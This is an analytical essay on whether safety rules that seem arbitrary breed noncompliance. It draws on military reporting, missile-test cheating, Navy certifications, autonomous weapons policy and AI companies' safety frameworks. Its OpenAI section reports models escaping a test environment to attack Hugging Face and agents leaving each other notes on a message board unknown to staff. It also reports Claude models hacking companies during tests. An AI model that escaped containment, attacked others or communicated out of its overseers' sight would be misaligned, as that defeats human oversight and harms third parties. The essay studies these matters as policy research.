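Wong and Gerras attribute the officers' easy consciences to "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing that a decision is a moral one. The first false signature may trouble an officer, but after many more, signing is just a way to get through the paperwork. Distance also makes lying easier, since an officer who would never lie to a superior's face may be comfortable falsely ticking a box on a form.

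Wong and Gerras thought that all the other excuses seemed to rest on the belief that the requirement was unreasonable or "dumb". This supports claim (a), but a sensible requirement can also be impossible to meet. Preventing sexual assault is obviously worthwhile, yet a commander with 297 days of tasks and only 256 days to do them in must neglect something, whatever she thinks of the tasks. Officers broke some rules because they were overloaded, and perceived arbitrariness helps to explain which ones they chose.

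### Whether the lying spread

Some of the false reports concerned serious matters. A captain changed a report on how close a lieutenant had been to a bomb, because the true distance might have forced the unit to evacuate him for a possible brain injury. Some companies fired back at attackers without knowing their exact location, and people who knew about it said nothing. American commanders rated the local forces they were training as poor at the start of a deployment and good at the end.

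The motives in these cases were mixed. The captain falsified the injury report because he feared that soldiers would die without a leader, and he didn't call the rule foolish. The commanders rated their own work flatteringly. An officer who discussed cash for local projects came closer to claim (b). He thought people more readily accepted misuse of that money because they saw fraud and waste at every level of the Army.

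Other officers distinguished between the rules. One said that soldiers sent prompt and accurate reports when they met the enemy or needed to evacuate casualties, because everybody knew what those reports were for. Another was careful with anything his commander would use to make a decision, and less careful with figures he sent to a staff office and never heard about again.

A third officer's account conflicts with the claim about enemy contact, and suggests another way a pointless rule can do damage. Every contact required a "storyboard", a set of slides describing the incident. Soldiers thought the storyboards were useless, so some avoided them by not reporting the contact. They may still have respected reporting itself, but the Army had attached a pointless task to it, and they could avoid that task only by not reporting. An AI company that demands a ten-page form with every report of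 strange model behaviour should expect fewer reports, and it can fix this by dropping the form.

Officers also disagreed about which rules were trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report a soldier who fired a weapon by accident, if nobody was hurt and the unit dealt with it. Others, especially in combat units, considered an accidental shot a serious breach that they had a duty to report. If each officer decides privately which rules to report on honestly, some will treat important rules as trivial, even if none of them feels contempt for the rules in general.

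This evidence has large gaps. Wong and Gerras did not select officers at random, count how many had lied, or compare overloaded units with others. They also did not show that officers who lied about training later lied about combat. An Army study in 1970 had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant", so the problem is old, and this evidence does not show that it was growing. The discussions make it fairly likely that an army that tolerates false reports on trivial matters also gets some on serious ones. They are much weaker evidence that the trivial lies caused the serious ones, because overwork and ambition could have caused both.

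In 2018 the Army's civilian head, Mark Esper, dropped several requirements, including an online form about travel risks that soldiers had to complete before going on leave. Researchers could test whether overload or attitudes better explain false reports by comparing how accurately units reported the condition of their vehicles before and after that change, using physical inspections as a check. Overload would be the likelier explanation if accuracy improved most in the units that gained the most time, while an equal improvement in units that gained little time would point towards attitudes.

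### Perfect scores in the missile force

US nuclear missile officers cheated on tests they could have passed, so impossible workloads can't fully explain the cheating. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency exams. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing that March, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said an inquiry had substantiated 79 of the 88 cases it reviewed. According to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), the officers implicated made up about a fifth of the entire missile crew force.

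The pass mark was 90 percent, and Wilson said that none of the officers needed the answers to reach it. But commanders sometimes decided promotions on scores alone, so officers felt they had to score 100. The Observer-Reporter quoted the inquiry's finding that leaders pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short. The trouble came from this unwritten standard of perfection. The written standard was reasonable, and there is little sign that the officers who cheated objected to it.

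Adam Lowther, who served on the inquiry team, describes a longer decline in *A year later* (2015). He recounts that the Air Force cut the missile force's staff after the Cold War and left crews to drive up to three hours to work in vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them. He argues that officers became more likely to commit deliberate violations once they believed that nobody valued them. Fujii-Takamoto also blames decades of neglect, and criticises the official inquiry for leaving out that history. If they are right, an organisation's apparent indifference to its mission can spread contempt even when no particular rule is senseless. But both were explaining a scandal after the fact, and neither measured officers' beliefs before the cheating began.

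The demand for perfection applied at all three missile bases, yet the inquiry found cheating only at Malmstrom. This suggests that pressure alone wasn't enough to cause cheating, and that the four officers at the centre of the ring contributed to it. However, investigators discovered the ring by chance, when they searched officers' phones in a drugs case. At the other bases they relied on focus groups, interviews with leaders, and asking crew members to disclose anything that might disqualify them from duty. Officers who would cheat to protect their careers were unlikely to answer honestly.

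The Air Force changed the tests to pass or fail, then replaced them with extra practice in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without punishment. That removed the reward for a perfect score. AI companies could create the same bad incentive by ranking teams on how few safety problems their models show, since a team can improve its rank by checking for problems less carefully.

### Expired certifications at sea

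In 2017 four US Navy ships had accidents in the western Pacific. Two of them, the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that ships based in Japan had been sailing with expired certifications, which are supposed to show that a crew can perform particular tasks.

When a certification lapsed, the ship's crew had to write a plan that described the risk and how they would reduce it. Headquarters then had to decide whether the ship was fit for its mission. These lapses were meant to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one. Almost all the plans for ships based at Yokosuka listed lack of training time as the cause and more training later as the remedy, so they did nothing to protect the crews in the meantime.

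The ships had little chance of complying. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), testimony from Congress's audit office, reported that the Navy's planned schedules gave cruisers and destroyers based in the United States 26 percent of their time for training and gave those based in Japan none. Among the Japan-based ships, the share of warfare certifications that had expired rose from 7 percent in January 2015 to 37 percent in June 2017. Crews told the Navy's reviewers that their captains seemed unable to refuse a mission, whatever the effect on the ship.

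Lapsed certifications are a poor explanation for the Fitzgerald and McCain crashes. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired certifications in areas that included seamanship. According to GantNews, the Fitzgerald had let 15 of its 22 certifications expire, but the McCain had let only seven of 22 expire (32 percent), which was slightly better than the group's average.

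All four ships also held valid navigation certifications. The *Comprehensive Review* found that the navigation tests relied heavily on checklists and did not show whether sailors on the bridge and those tracking nearby ships could work as a team. The surface warfare certification, which required some of that teamwork, had lapsed on all four ships between nine and 17 months earlier. For claim (c), the number of certifications a ship lacks matters much less than which ones it lacks and whether the tests behind them measure anything useful.

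The *Comprehensive Review* also argued that leaders had marginalised the standard by routinely using ships that didn't meet it. As with NASA's waivers, the exceptions weakened the rule itself, and this didn't require anyone to think the training was senseless. An AI company could watch for this by tracking the share of its teams working under an exemption. It could also reject any exemption whose only safeguard is a promise to comply later.

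### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | Army reports | Missile tests | Navy certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that seemed senseless | Officers often gave this as a reason | Little sign that officers rejected the tests | Little sign that sailors rejected the training |
| Overload | More required training than available days | Too few staff and constant inspections | No training time in the planned schedule |
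| Career pressure | Honest officers feared standing out | Scores affected promotion | Captains seemed unable to refuse missions |
| Weak leadership | Superiors accepted figures they doubted | Leaders demanded perfection and condoned help | Headquarters accepted plans that didn't reduce the risk |

Even if everyone had received an excellent explanation of every rule, the Army's commanders would still have been 41 days short, the missile officers would still have wanted promotion, and the Navy's crews would still have had no time to train. Better explanations might have changed which reports Army officers falsified, but the number of false reports would probably have been about the same.

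Wong and Gerras recommend that a central authority examine the total burden of all requirements, because each headquarters believes in the ones it adds. They also recommend checking minor matters by sampling instead of asking for an officer's signature. Leaders, they argue, should aim for full compliance but accept an honest report of 85 percent, which is about the most that was possible according to the 2002 figures. The Army could make these changes without first deciding whether the main problem is overload or senseless rules, because they would help in either case.

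### Human judgement over weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons could present military operators with a similar problem. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive calls for "appropriate" human judgement, but this does not have to include approving each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

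Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need this review, even if software finds and ranks the possible targets. If the operator approves whatever the software suggests, a semi-autonomous weapon behaves much like an autonomous one without having gone through the stricter review.

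Suppose checking a target properly takes ten minutes, and software sends an operator 30 targets an hour. She can check six at most. She must either delay the other 24 or approve them unchecked, and if the software is usually right, approving them will soon feel like a formality. She may strongly believe in human judgement and still think pressing the approval button doesn't involve any.

Human review of AI-selected targets may have become a formality in Gaza. In *'Lavender'*, published in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported on an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they might spend about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. One described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets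 independently. Abraham relied on six anonymous sources, so his account can't show how common the practice was.

Operators can also approve too readily because they trust the software. During the Iraq war in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew who fired on the British plane had about a minute to decide. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, blamed uncritical trust in automation and inadequate training. Explaining why human judgement matters would do little to help crews who already believed they were exercising it.

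In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to be wary of its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short training course could therefore make operators worse at questioning a system before it made them better. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, surveyed officers at US war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) and found that they could support using AI-enabled weapons they did not trust, so an officer's approval of a system is poor evidence that she believes it is right.

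Neither study measured whether participants thought a rule on human judgement was arbitrary, and the participants in the first were members of the public. In a better test, researchers would secretly insert false targets into operators' training exercises, vary how much time the operators had, and count how many false targets they caught. They would also ask the operators beforehand whether they thought the approval step was worthwhile. Airport security agencies already add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. This measures screeners' attention and also gives them a reason to keep looking, since they sometimes find something.

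### Maven and the school at Minab

Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff find and prioritise targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. That pace alone doesn't show that anyone approved a strike carelessly, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams had shared them equally, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target.

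One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

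None of this shows that anyone involved thought a rule was arbitrary. Outdated intelligence could have misled an officer who followed every procedure. If someone ignored a warning, investigators would need to know who received it and why that person did nothing. To establish over-reliance on AI, they would need to know what the person who approved the strike checked and how long the check took. With that information, Minab could become useful evidence about human approval, but at present it supports neither claim (a) nor claim (b).

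### Who may limit a military AI system

Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought openly over who may set the rules for military AI. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

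The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) describes the central point as the Pentagon's freedom not to rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential missions. Commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do, and a company might change how it interprets its own limits during a war.

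Anthropic argues that the designation punishes a company for refusing the government's terms. In its petition to the court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. This complaint about procedural justice could be valid even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

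The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation before it, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

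Anthropic openly refused a new contract term rather than secretly breaking a rule, so this dispute is not an example of claim (a). But it could affect how people regard the rules that follow. A soldier may agree that Claude should not control a weapon by itself and still resent a company for forbidding it. An engineer at Anthropic may accept that the Pentagon has a legal right to demand "any lawful use" but think the demand illegitimate. In Tyler's theory, either would be less willing to follow the rule when nobody was watching, even if the reasons for it were good.

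## The record of AI companies

No published study appears to have measured both what staff at the leading AI companies think of their safety rules and how closely they follow them, so nobody knows whether engineers there behave as Tyler's theory predicts. The nearest attempt is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, which is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers the concerns employees could raise, how companies evaluate those concerns, and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI doesn't list rule-following among the topics, so the results probably won't test claim (a). AIWI could help fill this gap by also asking employees which safety rule makes the least sense to them and how often people on their team skip it.

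The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assessed companies' safety frameworks and concluded that they have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's seven reviewers relied mostly on public material, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. A company with good rules could do well in such an assessment even if its engineers ignored them.

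The remaining evidence comes from companies' own admissions, leaks, news reports and interviews. Most of it is about executives deciding to release a model or change a policy, but claim (a) is mainly about the people who must carry out the policy.

### Missed requirements at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of conditional promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards, and would pause if it could not. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year.

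| Requirement | What Anthropic did | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities every three months | Finished one round three days late, to improve the tests | Extended the interval to six months |
| Use the sample tasks named in the policy to test autonomy | Used different tasks without amending the policy | Clarified the wording |
| Draw out a model's full abilities in tests | Left out some basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps |
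| Allow a margin for a sixfold increase in scale | Ran tests in one area that weren't designed to establish the margin | Noted that current methods can't measure it confidently |

The late tests and the substituted tasks fit claim (a) fairly well. The staff apparently thought that following the policy exactly would produce worse tests, so they departed from it. The sixfold margin was closer to an impossible requirement, like the Army's 297 days of training. But leaving out basic techniques made the tests weaker, and nothing suggests that anyone objected to those techniques.

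Anthropic itself judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but it did publish them, while few of the officers Wong and Gerras studied felt able to admit their own. There is no sign that the lapses led staff to neglect other rules, though a company's summary of its own compliance would be unlikely to reveal such neglect.

Anthropic ran its tests three days late, a delay of about 3 percent of the three-month interval, and responded by doubling the interval to six months. This went much further than the lapse required, since a two-week grace period would have covered the delay. Anthropic said the short interval led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but the longer one also gives a model more time to acquire a dangerous ability before anyone checks. Anthropic could show that the change fixed the problem by publishing evidence that the six-month tests detect more.

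A change in May 2025 is harder to call a repair. The policy's stricter security standard, called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"), had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working on behalf of a state. That month, when Anthropic first applied the standard, it widened the exception to cover sophisticated insiders generally. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on the policy, later wrote that colleagues had disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even skilled engineers with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The amendment clarified what engineers had to achieve, but it also meant the standard no longer covered some of the people best placed to steal a model.

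Anthropic's procedure for changing its safety policy should prevent hasty amendments, but not ones that senior managers want, and it gives engineers no formal say. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a company spokesperson disputed that the policy could be "updated at any time". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account.

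Anthropic has since updated the policy four times between April and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One update clarified a threshold after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Such quick corrections may reassure engineers, but they could also make each threshold look temporary.

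### The end of the commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

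In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for revising the policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes stopping top-priority attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

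Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop work while its competitors continued. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a perverse incentive that could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure.

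Karnofsky also argued something very close to claims (a) and (b). He warned that people who think a safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its letter and forget its spirit when they implement it, and that overly demanding policies could turn many people against safety work in general. So at least one senior person at an AI company took both claims seriously enough to help rewrite its main safety policy. But he did not report that engineers had behaved this way, and he had been pressing for the change for about a year.

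The spillover he does describe is of a different kind. The security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many more kinds of attack. A specific public commitment took up the time, much as the compliance budget theory predicts for individual employees, and this did not require anyone to lose respect for the other protections.

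Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Other critics said employees had told them the policy would bind the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse changes in the new version. Karnofsky replies that he always expected the first policy to be revised heavily, and that early proposals for such policies had allowed companies to continue if less careful competitors were racing ahead.

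Anthropic fixed some parts of a poorly fitting policy. It sensibly stopped treating ambiguous test results as conclusive, and staff can now report a high risk without triggering a shutdown. But the company could always have complied with the old policy by pausing, an option the overloaded Army commanders did not have. Anthropic decided that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good, and it may be right, but it lowered the standard for its own conduct when it dropped its promise to stop.

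How much protection this removed depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. In Schauer's terms, a commitment was never entrenched if the company revises it when it becomes too burdensome. If Anthropic would have abandoned the pause at the last moment anyway, the promise gave outsiders false assurance, and they now get more frequent risk reports instead.

The effect on engineers is unknown. Karnofsky acknowledges that people at Anthropic have debated whether the roadmap will motivate staff as strongly as the old commitments did. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to provide enough motivation. Anthropic could look for spillover by comparing how often its teams missed other safety deadlines in the six months before and after February 2026.

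### Rules that companies decided did not apply

Gallagher, writing about findings by the Midas Project, a campaign group, describes three releases in which companies said their frameworks did not require what critics thought they required.

| Company | Rule | Release | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model with "High" ability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safety report admitted that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
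| Google | A meaningful gain in ability requires new risk tests | An updated Deep Think mode, with no new risk tests published at launch | It ran on an older model whose tests still applied |
| xAI | A model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test can't be released | Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent | The model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply |

xAI's reason is the clearest example of perceived arbitrariness, because the company argued that a rule with a sensible purpose did not fit the case. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding system that acts by itself. xAI had published the limit only a week earlier, so changing circumstances can't have made it obsolete. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. It may have been slightly more honest, or the company may have worked on it until it passed, like the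 engineer who splits a training run to stay under a threshold.

Google later said it had carried out additional safety tests before the launch. If so, the disagreement is partly about what Google published, and its safety work may not have suffered. In OpenAI's case, two outside commentators concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

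None of these accounts shows what the engineers thought. The companies wrote the rules, interpreted them and benefited from the interpretation. An employee who breaks a rule usually has to worry that a manager will interpret it differently, but in these cases the managers chose the interpretation.

Vague thresholds don't always lead to weaker protection. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that its model required them. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold that required such a report. It explained that ruling out the threshold had become more subjective than it would like. These precautions were manageable for the company in a way that a pause, which could have been ruinous, was not. Uncertainty about a rule seems to matter most when compliance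 would be burdensome, which suggests that burden explains these decisions better than arbitrariness does.

### OpenAI before and after its models escaped

In 2022 Microsoft, then OpenAI's closest partner, tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the required approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed it. Nobody has shown that Microsoft's staff thought the approval was pointless, and haste would explain the test just as well.

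Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. He left OpenAI in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. His distrust of the company's leaders made him want stricter rules.

OpenAI employees also wanted more protection in 2026. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, two employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

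No engineer had to break a rule for this to happen. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability fully. That exception was reasonable, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But it meant that containing the models depended almost entirely on the test environment.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had always closely monitored its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), but only for the "highest risk workloads". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the model that escaped was never monitored. Agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know existed. The monitoring rule was under-inclusive in Schauer's sense, so engineers could have followed it perfectly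 without discovering the danger.

Other companies make similar exceptions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run their most powerful models internally before putting safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic has said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Chan called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not link them to a particular one.

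Even when company rules permit it, working with unguarded models every day may lead engineers to think of safeguards as something for customers. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but a company could reduce the risk by letting staff switch off a safeguard only if they name what will protect against the same harm in the meantime.

The escape led to much stricter rules. In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, held back its largest training run, and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company paused again in September after another escape. OpenAI said in its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's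 output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Software enforces most of these measures, so high compliance doesn't show that engineers respect them. If the compliance budget theory is right, any damage would appear in duties that software doesn't enforce. OpenAI could check whether staff became slower to investigate minor alarms after August. But staff had also just watched a model attack another company, which probably made them more careful, so a steady response time wouldn't prove that the new rules did no harm.

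### Three dismissals and a rule about information

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

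The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts differ on whether the researchers broke rules on sensitive information and whether OpenAI had another motive for enforcing them. Neither suggests that the researchers thought such rules were senseless. Judging whether OpenAI applied them consistently would require knowing what the three shared, what the policy said about sharing it, and how OpenAI had treated colleagues who gave evaluators similar material. Little of this is public, and a company may have good reasons not to publish sensitive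 information to prove that somebody mishandled it.

The case could change their colleagues' behaviour whichever side is right. A researcher who can't tell where the limit lies may stop giving METR information that she is allowed to share, which would weaken outside evaluation. This spillover would come from fear rather than contempt for the rules. OpenAI could limit it by giving staff written examples of what they may tell an evaluator, and by letting an independent reviewer compare how it treats similar cases.

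### Staff who wanted stricter rules

Most public complaints about safety rules from employees at AI companies have been that the rules are too weak or that nobody enforces them. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern among workers at leading companies. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 as concern about the risks grew.

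This record overrepresents employees who want more safety. An engineer who thinks a review is a waste of time has little reason to contact a journalist or sign an open letter. She can complain to a colleague or skip the review. The public complaints therefore show that many employees care about safety, but not how many others think the rules are excessive.

Speed and commercial pressure explain the known cases better than perceived arbitrariness does. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited a release date, and Gallagher notes that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the end of its commitments by saying competitors were "blazing ahead". Vague rules made it easier for companies to say they had complied. Executives also had the final say, and OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to overrule their safety advisers.

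Commercial pressure and perceived arbitrariness overlap as explanations for noncompliance, because a rule that delays a launch tends to look less sensible to someone who wants to launch. A company could try to separate the two by checking whether its teams follow the same rule when no deadline is near. If they do, pressure is probably the main cause, but if they still skip it, they may think the rule is pointless.

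### Checklists and documentation

Researchers have interviewed people who build AI systems about ethics reviews and paperwork, though mostly before today's frontier safety frameworks existed. These studies concerned problems such as unfair treatment of minorities, not catastrophes. But they cover the people who fill in the forms, who are almost absent from the company cases.

Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to answer a standard set of questions about their datasets. The questions are meant to make people think about possible harms, such as what could go wrong if a dataset leaves out part of the population. The practitioners did not connect the questions with that purpose. They wanted documentation that suited their work, fitted into their existing tools, and was automated where possible.

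This is the simplest kind of perceived arbitrariness, because people were following instructions without understanding their purpose. It also shows a risk in reducing the burden. Software that fills in a form automatically saves time, but it defeats the form's purpose if the form was meant to make somebody think.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design an AI fairness checklist. They found that fairness efforts were often improvised and depended on a few committed individuals. A formal checklist could support those people, since it is easier to delay a product by pointing to a required step than by voicing a personal worry. But Madaio and colleagues warned that people may misuse a checklist that doesn't reflect how they work. For example, an engineer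 could truthfully tick a box saying she has "considered fairness" after only a few seconds' thought.

Some practitioners accept a rule but think it applies to someone else. David Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 people who develop AI, many of whom worked on components that others would build into products. The interviewees often saw the actions recommended in ethics guidelines as another person's job or beyond their own power. The company would have to name the person who must do a check, since clearly explaining why it matters wouldn't help much here.

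Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to put ethical principles into practice. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and they took personal risks when they raised problems. They didn't think the principles were senseless, but their companies had adopted the principles and then rewarded people for other things, as the managers of the aluminium plant did with their yellow lines.

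These studies support part of claim (a), that unexplained paperwork gets superficial answers. They don't test claim (b), because none of them measured whether people who dismissed one form became careless with other rules.

### Safety cases instead of fixed rules

A checklist records that steps were completed, but in a safety case the developer must also explain why those steps are enough to make the system safe. Buhl and colleagues trace the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people questioned whether this approach encouraged companies to think about safety as a whole.

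A safety case consists of a safety objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. In one of Buhl and colleagues' examples, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The developer must assume that the system is unsafe until shown otherwise. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe.

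A safety case for a rule against connecting models to the internet would describe the danger, report tests of how well the isolation works, and specify which models the argument covers. An engineer working on a tiny, harmless model could then see whether the reason applied to her work. If it didn't, she could request an exemption on those grounds, and the decision wouldn't have to depend on whether her manager liked her.

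Karnofsky offers some evidence that written reasons affect behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. He says that when colleagues later considered weakening a safeguard or granting a customer an exemption, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He finds this healthy because it discourages risky changes without forbidding sensible ones. He worked on the report, so he isn't neutral, but his account is more direct evidence than most of what AI companies have published about how their staff treat safety rules.

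Safety cases also make it easier for a company to persuade itself that a model is safe. A fixed limit of 50 percent is hard to argue with, although xAI did. A team that wants to release a model can usually find some argument that it is safe, and its reviewers may want the release too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics say they create false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

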